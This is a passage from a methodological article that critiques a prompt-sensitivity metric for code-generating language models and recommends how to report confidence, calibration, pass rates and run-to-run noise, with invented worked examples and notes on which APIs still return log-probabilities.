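| CodeLlama-7B | 0.36 | −0.032 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | −0.010 | 0.82 | 2% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.43 | +0.022 | 0.83 | None |

Qwen-1.5B has the highest elasticity, which indicates the most stability, even though its already low pass rate fell by about 90%. That percentage is imprecise because the pass rate corresponds to only about five tasks. Llama 3.1 has a lower elasticity even though it lost almost nothing overall, because elasticity counts both gains and losses on individual tasks as changes, along with any sampling noise.

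Qwen-32B's pass rate is surprisingly low next to the 0.82 of a much smaller Qwen model. Cut-off output or errors in extracting the programs might explain this, and could also have affected the model's apparent sensitivity.

### A scale that stops at two-thirds

Ma and colleagues describe AUC-E as a scale from 0 to 1, but its formula can't produce a value above 0.667. It weights the three elasticities by 1, 4 and 1, which add up to 6, but divides by 9. The weights come from Simpson's rule, a standard way to estimate the area under a curve. The interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3, so dividing the area by its width, 0.2, would give a divisor of 6. The error may have come from dividing by 0.3 instead, which gives 9.

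The published score for Qwen-1.5B fits the printed formula. Its elasticities were 0.969, 0.969 and 0.970, so AUC-E is 5.815 / 9 = 0.646. Dividing by 6 instead would give 0.969. A reader would conclude from 0.646 that the model was moderately stable, when its stability is close to the maximum.

The divisor doesn't affect the ranking of models, but other published numbers are inconsistent. CodeLlama-34B's elasticities give an AUC-E of 0.552, but the text reports 0.542 and a chart shows 0.574 for the large Llama group, which contains only that model. These gaps matter because all 14 models' scores lie within a range of 0.24. The paper also lists equal weighting of the distances as a limitation, although its formula gives the middle distance two-thirds of the weight.

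### How much 16 samples vary by chance

Pass rates from 16 programs vary by chance just as agreement scores from 16 samples do. For a task that a model solves half the time, two runs of the same prompt differ on average by

C(32, 16) / 2³² ≈ 0.14

so elasticity based on pass rates would be about 0.86 even if wording had no effect. Most of the models in the study had elasticities of about 0.75 to 0.85.

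The average over a whole benchmark should include less noise than this, because many tasks are easier or harder. The difference due to chance is 0.08 at a pass rate of 90% and zero at 0% or 100%, which gives a model that always fails another advantage. Unequal weights, however, add noise. If one program has nearly all the weight, SoftExec is close to either 0 or 1, and two runs on a task with a 50% pass rate would differ by 0.5 on average if likelihood were unrelated to correctness.

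Averaging over 30 variants doesn't remove the noise, because PromptSE takes the absolute value of each difference first, so chance rises and falls can't cancel. Generating more programs per prompt would reduce it. With 100, the number Wang and colleagues used to check their own robustness measures, the chance difference at a 50% pass rate would fall to about 0.06.

PromptSELight averages the variants' pass rates before comparing them with the original prompt's. In the 50% example, averaging lowers the difference due to chance to about 0.10, but it can also hide a large effect. Suppose a model solves a task half the time with the original prompt, always with half the variants and never with the others. PromptSELight gives an elasticity of 1, while PromptSE with equal weights gives 0.5.

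Across the 14 models, the two versions of AUC-E had a rank correlation of 0.72. They differed by 0.040 on average, about a sixth of the range between the most and least stable models. This agreement is adequate for the rough screening the paper recommends, but not for separating models with similar scores.

### Are performance and stability decoupled?

The abstract describes performance and stability as "largely decoupled optimization objectives". The main evidence is a rank correlation of −0.433 between pass@1 and AUC-E, with a p-value of 0.122 and a 95% interval from −0.875 to 0.249. That interval includes a strong trade-off, no relationship and a weak positive relationship, so the result doesn't establish either independence or a trade-off. With only 14 models, a correlation would need a magnitude of at least about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

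Ma and colleagues also sorted the models into four groups by high or low performance and high or low stability. The groups contained 3, 4, 4 and 3 models, which weakly suggests that performance and stability are independent, but 14 models are too few for a strong test. If seven models were high and seven low on each measure, even groups of 2, 5, 5 and 2 would give a p-value of about 0.29.

Part of the negative correlation comes from how elasticity works, because a model that nearly always fails is bound to look stable. The pass rates inferred from the calibration chart give a correlation of about −0.42, close to the published value. Leaving out Qwen-1.5B weakens the correlation to about −0.28.

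### Calibration errors that follow the pass rate

The reported calibration errors range from 0.055 for Qwen-1.5B, which fails almost every task, to 0.622 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Qwen-1.5B therefore has the best calibration score, but if the confidence values are close to 0, a model can lower its calibration error by failing more often.

Qwen-32B's calibration error was 0.295 with neutral wording but only 0.02 to 0.06 with the eight emotional wordings. Its SoftExec also fell by 0.25 to 0.28 with the emotional wordings, so the apparent improvement in calibration probably reflects the loss of correct programs.

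In the paper's chart, all five Qwen models had lower calibration errors with anxious, frustrated and stressed wording than with neutral wording. However, the paper suggests that tense, negative prompts make some models' confidence less accurate, particularly in the Qwen family.

Qwen-1.5B's overall error, 0.055, is also higher than all nine of its errors for individual emotions, which range from 0.007 to 0.029. If the bins and confidence values stay the same, pooling the programs can't raise the error above the highest of these, so the two sets of figures must come from different calculations. The overall figures would fit a calculation that used SoftExec's weights as confidence, since those average 1/16, or about 0.06, for every model.

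Ma and colleagues keep confidence and correctness separate in one plot, which shows how often each model produced overconfident failures and low-confidence successes. Overconfident failures range from about 4% to 18%, and low-confidence successes from about 0% to 16%. They don't give the thresholds for high and low confidence, so other researchers can't compare their own models with these. If the rates are shares of all programs, they also depend on the pass rate, because a model that passes 3% of the time can't have more than 3% low-confidence successes.

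### Emotion or any change of wording?

Rewriting the prompts clearly affected some models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's SoftExec score fell by 0.307, which is far too much to be chance over 164 tasks. Most of the rewritten prompts must have kept their meaning, because Llama 3.1 did nearly as well with them as with the originals. But Qwen2.5-Coder's drop was largest for the lightest rewrites and shrank to 0.248 and then 0.214 as the rewriting became heavier. If emotional style were the cause, heavier rewrites should presumably have done more harm. Any change to the published wording might have had the same effect, for instance if the model had learned the benchmark's prompts during training.

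Neutral paraphrases would help settle this, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?*. When they paraphrased a sentence in medical questions, a model's answer changed 14.1% of the time. When they changed the patient's gender, it changed 14.9% of the time, which would look like gender bias on its own, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. They recommend comparing a targeted change with paraphrases that alter about as many tokens, and with repeated runs of the original prompt. PromptSE reports neither comparison.

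Yang and colleagues also provide some support for using probabilities. As with greedy decoding, a count of changed answers misses any shift in probability that leaves the answer the same. In their tests, measures that compared the full answer probabilities, without considering whether the answer was right, were much better at detecting real effects.

Scoring by likelihood can also exaggerate sensitivity to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and found that much of the sensitivity came from scoring answers by log-likelihood or from rejecting correct answers with unexpected phrasing. Running a program's tests avoids rejecting correct answers for their phrasing, but SoftExec could reintroduce the problem with log-likelihood scoring.

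Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their templates simplify how people express emotion and that using DeepSeek to write the variants may have introduced bias. They tested only English prompts for short Python tasks, and even in September 2025 the models they chose didn't include recent ones with different kinds of training. They don't appear to have published a revised version since.

*Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is a later study that tests social wording with plain pass rates. The researchers put flattery, threats, appeals to friendship and other persuasion tactics before coding tasks. They left the task descriptions unchanged so the added wording couldn't accidentally alter the requirements. They also included a neutral request and ran each prompt three times on four of their five open-weight models. They generated about 123,000 programs for LiveCodeBench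 and 57,000 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

Deaconu and colleagues found that prompts applying pressure, such as a warning of "very negative consequences", were associated with less correct and less secure code. They didn't measure confidence, so it is unknown whether the models also became less confident under pressure.

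## How to report confidence and correctness together

A report should give confidence and correctness separately, because SoftExec can't show whether one or both have changed. It should also give both measurements for every task and group the tasks by how their test results changed. Averages alone can't show this pattern, since confidence may fall on tasks where the code still works and stay the same on tasks where it breaks.

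### An invented example with 200 tasks

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 200 tasks using the original prompt, then another using a reworded prompt that asks for the same thing. Confidence is the average token probability. All numbers in this example are invented.

| | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 70% | 68% |
| Mean confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Someone who saw only this table would probably conclude that the rewording barely affected the code and made the model slightly less confident. The model also looks better calibrated, since the gap between mean confidence and pass rate narrows from 25 to 22 percentage points. The next table groups the same tasks by test result.

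| Original | Reworded | Tasks | Mean confidence, original | Mean confidence, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 128 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Pass | Fail | 12 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Fail | Pass | 8 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Fail | Fail | 52 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The number of passing programs fell by only four, but 20 programs switched between passing and failing. Confidence dropped by 0.06 where the code still passes and by only 0.01 where the rewording broke it. The 12 broken programs now have higher mean confidence than the 128 that still pass. A user who accepted only programs with a confidence of at least 0.92 would accept a typical broken program and reject a typical working one.

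An exact paired test (McNemar's test) uses only the 20 flips to check whether the rewording broke more programs than it repaired. If breaking and repairing were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time (p = 0.50). The split would have to be at least 15 to 5 for p to fall below 0.05, so there is no good evidence that the rewording lowers the pass rate.

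That test can't show whether the rewording caused the flips. Checking that requires running the original prompts a second time. Suppose 6 results flip between the two original runs. When these 6 flips are compared task by task with the 20 after rewording, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.009 or less, depending on how many tasks flipped both times. So the rewording changed results on individual tasks, even though the gains nearly offset the losses.

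The usual measures of confidence lead to different conclusions about what happened. For the table below, suppose that confidence follows a bell curve among the passing programs and another among the failing ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Measure | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence of passing programs | 0.958 | 0.901 |
| Mean confidence of failing programs | 0.930 | 0.898 |
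| ECE | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Skill | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.55 |

ECE and skill both improve slightly because the lower confidence is closer to the pass rate. But AUROC falls almost to chance, so confidence no longer helps much in finding the failing programs.

### What a full report contains

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The confidence score, the tokens it covers, and whether the software recorded probabilities before or after the temperature adjustment | The adjustment can change the recorded values a lot |
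| The model version, the date and the decoding settings | Greedy decoding can hide changes that sampling would reveal |
| The version of the test suite and the rule for extracting code from the output | Both affect how many programs pass |
| How someone checked that each rewording keeps the meaning, and how many they rejected | A faithful answer to a changed request can fail the old tests |
| Results from a second run of the original prompts | Some results flip by chance |
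| The number of tasks in each of the four result groups, with mean confidence for each group | Averages can hide flips |
| ECE, AUROC and skill for each wording | One can improve while another gets worse |
| Confidence thresholds and the direction of AUROC, both chosen before seeing results | Reversing an AUROC below 0.5 afterwards can make a useless score look informative |
| The old program's confidence under the new prompt | It separates the effect of the wording from the effect of writing a different program |

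Researchers can choose confidence thresholds on a separate set of tasks with the original prompts, then leave them unchanged for the reworded prompts. Choosing a new threshold for each wording would hide the problem a user with a fixed threshold would face.

### Which prompt the probabilities come from

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) gives a checklist for comparing token probabilities with stated confidence. The researchers tested 20 combinations of five open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probabilities.

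That text was only the question in one condition and, in another, the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. Using the second instead of the first raised the average token score (here the normalised likelihood) from 0.149 to 0.732, and its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 in both conditions, so which score looked better depended on the prompt.

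Changing the prompt shifted the difference between the two scores by about as much as the difference measured with the bare question. For ECE, the average shift was 0.287 and the average difference with the bare question was 0.304. For AUROC, the shift was 0.189 and the difference was 0.145. On each measure, which score did better changed clearly in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, and little from the position of the answer.

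The ECE difference also depended on how the researchers defined a correct answer. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting one that contained it, changed the difference by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the generating prompt. Using different methods to estimate calibration error changed the difference by at most 0.027.

The checklist asks researchers to report:

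- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer
- whether the probability and the correctness label refer to that same answer
- the full prompt used for scoring, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's), and where the answer begins
- how they combined the token probabilities
- the rule for judging correctness and the required answer format
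- a ranking measure such as AUROC next to ECE, and how they estimated ECE
- paired intervals for the difference between two scores
- the source and exact text of any answer they gave the model to rate

The study covers short answers in English, so its numbers don't transfer to programs. Later tokens in a program depend heavily on the code before them, which might make the prompt less important, but nobody has tested this in the same way. The items still apply to code with little change. The last one matters when a model rates a program it didn't just write. In the study, supplying a correct answer in its reference spelling instead of another accepted spelling raised stated confidence by 0.114, while supplying a correct answer instead of a plausible wrong one raised it by only 0.056. A model's rating of a program might similarly depend on variable names or layout.

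The experiment also reveals a problem with rescoring. When a model's answers were scored under one prompt, those generated from that prompt had a token score 0.187 higher than those generated from a different prompt. When they were scored with only the bare question, the two sets differed by 0.008. Rescoring an old program under a new prompt is therefore likely to lower its confidence score partly because the new prompt didn't produce it.

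Scoring both programs under both prompts shows this. Here are invented averages for the example's 128 tasks that pass with both wordings.

| | Under the original prompt | Under the reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from the original prompt | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Programs from the reworded prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The rewording lowers confidence in the old programs by 0.08 but in the new ones by only 0.01, so reporting only the first row would make the model look more sensitive to wording than reporting only the second. To rescore programs accurately, researchers should save the tokens as well as the text, because retokenizing the text can give a different sequence.

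### An audit of 15 small models

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested 15 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their main results come from ten instruction-tuned models, and their results on confidence come from five of those ten. They used five benchmarks, three for text classification and two with multiple-choice questions. Every model answered the same 500 questions per benchmark under five prompts: a baseline paraphrase, a reordered instruction, a version with three worked examples, one with no explicit instruction, and one that changed the output format. On the multiple-choice questions, the changed format asked for step-by-step reasoning. Every model used greedy decoding.

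On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, the scoring software made five models look much less accurate when they were asked for reasoning. It took the first character of the output as the answer, so a model that began with "The" or "Let" usually got no credit, whatever answer it reached. Measured accuracy fell from between 71% and 90% to between 10% and 20%, and all five models scored worse than guessing. Searching the same outputs for phrases such as "Final answer" recovered 93.8% of the loss on average. Having each model add a single answer letter to its reasoning recovered 102.7%, slightly more than the original loss.

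The same thing could happen with code. If a rewording led a model to explain its plan before writing a program, and the extraction rule expected only code, every program would fail even though the model's ability hadn't changed. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the scoring rule and keeping the complete outputs so that others can rescore them. For code, the report should also state how many outputs the software couldn't extract a program from for each wording.

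The audit also compared two calculations that are both called token calibration error. One uses the raw probability of the model's chosen answer letter, and the other divides that by the total probability of all the valid letters. If A has a probability of 0.30, the other valid letters together have 0.10 and ordinary words have the rest, then confidence in A is 0.30 by the first method and 0.75 by the second. Switching between them changed ECE by an average of 0.149. The largest change was for Mistral-7B on a sentiment test, where ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with the adjusted ones.

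When a model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether its program is correct, researchers must choose whether to divide the probability of "Yes" by the total for both answers. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.40 and "No" has 0.10, confidence could be 0.40 without dividing or 0.80 after dividing by 0.50. Average token probability over a whole program doesn't have this ambiguity, since there is no short list of valid programs whose probabilities could be totaled.

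On MMLU-Pro, the harder multiple-choice benchmark, every model's stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above its accuracy. Some confidence values were also missing or unreadable. With the baseline paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a readable value for only 0.2% of its answers on the sentiment test, although most of its results with other prompt wordings had usable numbers. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this gap. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the share of answers with a readable confidence value for each prompt, and asking for confidence in at least two ways.

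Their last recommendation is to report the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across prompts. Model size did not reliably predict this gap. On the sentiment test, the gap was 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral-7B. Across the five benchmarks, the correlation between size and gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant with ten models. As with robust pass, comparing models fairly requires testing each on the same prompts.

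The audit didn't include code generation. It supports recording these choices in code studies, but its figures for overconfidence and robustness don't describe programs.

### How much identical runs differ

Rerunning an unchanged prompt shows how much confidence and test results vary on their own. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran ten general-knowledge questions 50 times each on four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position, and stopped comparing runs as soon as the text differed. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but most belonged to very unlikely tokens. About 1% varied by as much as 5%.

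The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and negligible near 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax function. If rounding changes a token's logit by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by approximately

p × (1 − p) × δ

At p = 0.5 the change is 0.25δ, but at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01δ. Average token probability should therefore be fairly stable for code, where most token probabilities are near 1. A score based on the lowest token probability is likely to vary more, because it depends on a token the model was unsure about. Anyone who uses such a score should measure its noise floor separately rather than use the average's.

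The variation grew with the number of prompts processed together, but was similar across models and hardware. Fu and colleagues didn't test code, and they used only one processor at a time, so results from large commercial services may vary more.

Commercial services can change over time too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token. The values fluctuated between requests to the same model. The team also found 37 larger, lasting shifts that suggested an unannounced change to the model or the system running it. All but three involved company-hosted open-weight models, so a hosted open-weight model may behave differently over time even if its name stays the same.

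If researchers run all the original prompts in June and all the rewordings in July, such a change could look like an effect of wording. They can avoid this by alternating between the original, the rewording and the rerun within each task.

### Error bars by task

For the pass rate, let d_i be the result for task i with the reworded prompt minus the result with the original, so d_i is −1 if the program broke, 1 if the rewording repaired it and 0 otherwise. With n tasks and an average difference of d̄, the paired standard error is

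SE = √[Σ (d_i − d̄)² / (n × (n − 1))]

In the 200-task example, the standard error of the paired difference is 2.2 percentage points. The pass rate changed by −2 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +2. Treating the two runs as if they used different tasks would give a standard error of 4.6 points, because it would count the differences in difficulty between tasks as noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences with standard errors for this reason, along with the correlation between the two sets of scores. To reduce noise, it suggests generating more answers to each question and advises against lowering the temperature.

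Results from rewordings of the same task aren't independent. Five paraphrases of each of 200 tasks give 1,000 results, but if all five results for a task always agree, the 1,000 contain no more information than 200 would. The true standard error is then √5 (about 2.2) times the one calculated by treating all 1,000 as independent. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for such comparisons, standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

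*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. For code, this means drawing 200 tasks at random with replacement from the 200, keeping every program and confidence score for each task drawn, and recalculating the measure. After thousands of draws, the reported range is the middle 95% of the values. This also works for changes in ECE and AUROC, which have no simple paired formula. For three or more wordings, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired formula to several sets of results on the same questions. It was written for comparing models, but the same calculation works for prompts.

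*A Calibrated Instrument* also uses limits fixed in advance to decide whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Suppose the researchers in the example had decided that a change of less than 5 points wouldn't matter. The interval extends to −6, so even with a p of 0.50, they would need more tasks before they could claim that the rewording was harmless.

### Who still provides log-probabilities

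In late 2026, researchers can't get log-probabilities from many of the leading commercial models.

| Models | Access to log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude models through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface | Field always empty |
| Gemini 3 models | No longer returned |
| Open-weight models on a researcher's own hardware | Full access |

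OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In models where it can, the log-probabilities describe the model without reasoning, so the pass rate in the same report also has to come from programs generated with reasoning off.

On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing logprobs were a bug. The reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intended. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users describe the feature stopping from one day to the next. Researchers should therefore save the raw values when they collect them.

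The choice of confidence score depends on which log-probabilities the API returns. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that they could get the log-probability of each token GPT-5.2 wrote, but that requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors. With only the written tokens' log-probabilities, one can calculate average token probability but not entropy, which also depends on the alternatives.

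Other providers do supply log-probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. These services returned log-probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so entropy calculated from them is approximate.

Providers also may not apply the decoding settings that researchers request. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page says that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, which rules out greedy decoding, and that the interface ignores the seed, a number that normally makes random draws repeatable. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* page says that setting the temperature in this mode causes no error but has no effect. A report that gives the requested temperature as 0 could therefore be wrong about how the model generated its programs. Researchers should check the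 provider's documentation and report the setting that was actually used.

### Reporting without log-probabilities

When a provider doesn't supply log-probabilities, researchers should state this in the report and leave token confidence blank. A smaller open-weight model can calculate token probabilities for the same program, but these measure the smaller model's confidence, so researchers have to name that model and put its scores in a separate column.

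Agreement among sampled programs is usually the best replacement, because it requires only the programs and some inputs to run them on. The report should give the number of samples, the source of the inputs, how timeouts and crashes were handled, and the agreement between two sets of samples from the original prompt. This method can be expensive with a large model, because sampling ten programs for each of the 200 tasks under three conditions (original, rerun and rewording) means generating 6,000 programs.

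Asking a model to state its confidence takes little compute. Researchers who do this should report the exact question, the scale, whether the model saw its own program or only the task, and the share of replies that contained a usable number. If the model gives a usable number for 95% of the original prompts but only 60% of the rewordings, comparing the two averages would mix a change in confidence with a change in which tasks are included. Researchers should instead compare only the tasks with a usable number in both conditions, and report the pass rate of the tasks left out.

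### Shorter versions

It is reasonable to object that the full protocol takes too much compute, since the rerun raises the number of programs in the 200-task example from 400 to 600. A team that can generate only 400 programs can use 133 tasks in all three conditions. This makes the intervals about 22% wider, but it is usually worthwhile because the team needs a rerun to estimate how many of the 20 flips to expect by chance. Rescoring adds little compute because the model reads each saved program in a single pass and generates nothing. Libraries such as *evalci* handle much of the statistical work.

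A low-cost version needs one rewording, one confidence score and one program per prompt. It should still include:

- the model, date, settings, test suite and meaning check
- a rerun of the original prompts
- the table of four result groups with mean confidence
- the raw outputs and token probabilities in a public file

Other researchers can then calculate AUROC, skill or a different score from the file without paying to generate the programs again.

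Readers may also object that nine items and several tables are too much to take in. Most of the items can go in an appendix, as long as the main text includes the flips and the confidence that goes with them. For the invented example, a paragraph is enough:

> Rewording the prompts changed the test result on 20 of 200 tasks, compared with 6 in a rerun of the original prompts. Twelve programs went from pass to fail and eight from fail to pass. The pass rate fell from 70% to 68% (95% interval for the change: −6 to +2 points). Average token probability fell by 0.06 where the code kept passing and by 0.01 where it started failing. The AUROC of average token probability fell from 0.84 to 0.55.

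With several rewordings, the same numbers fit in a table with one row for each.
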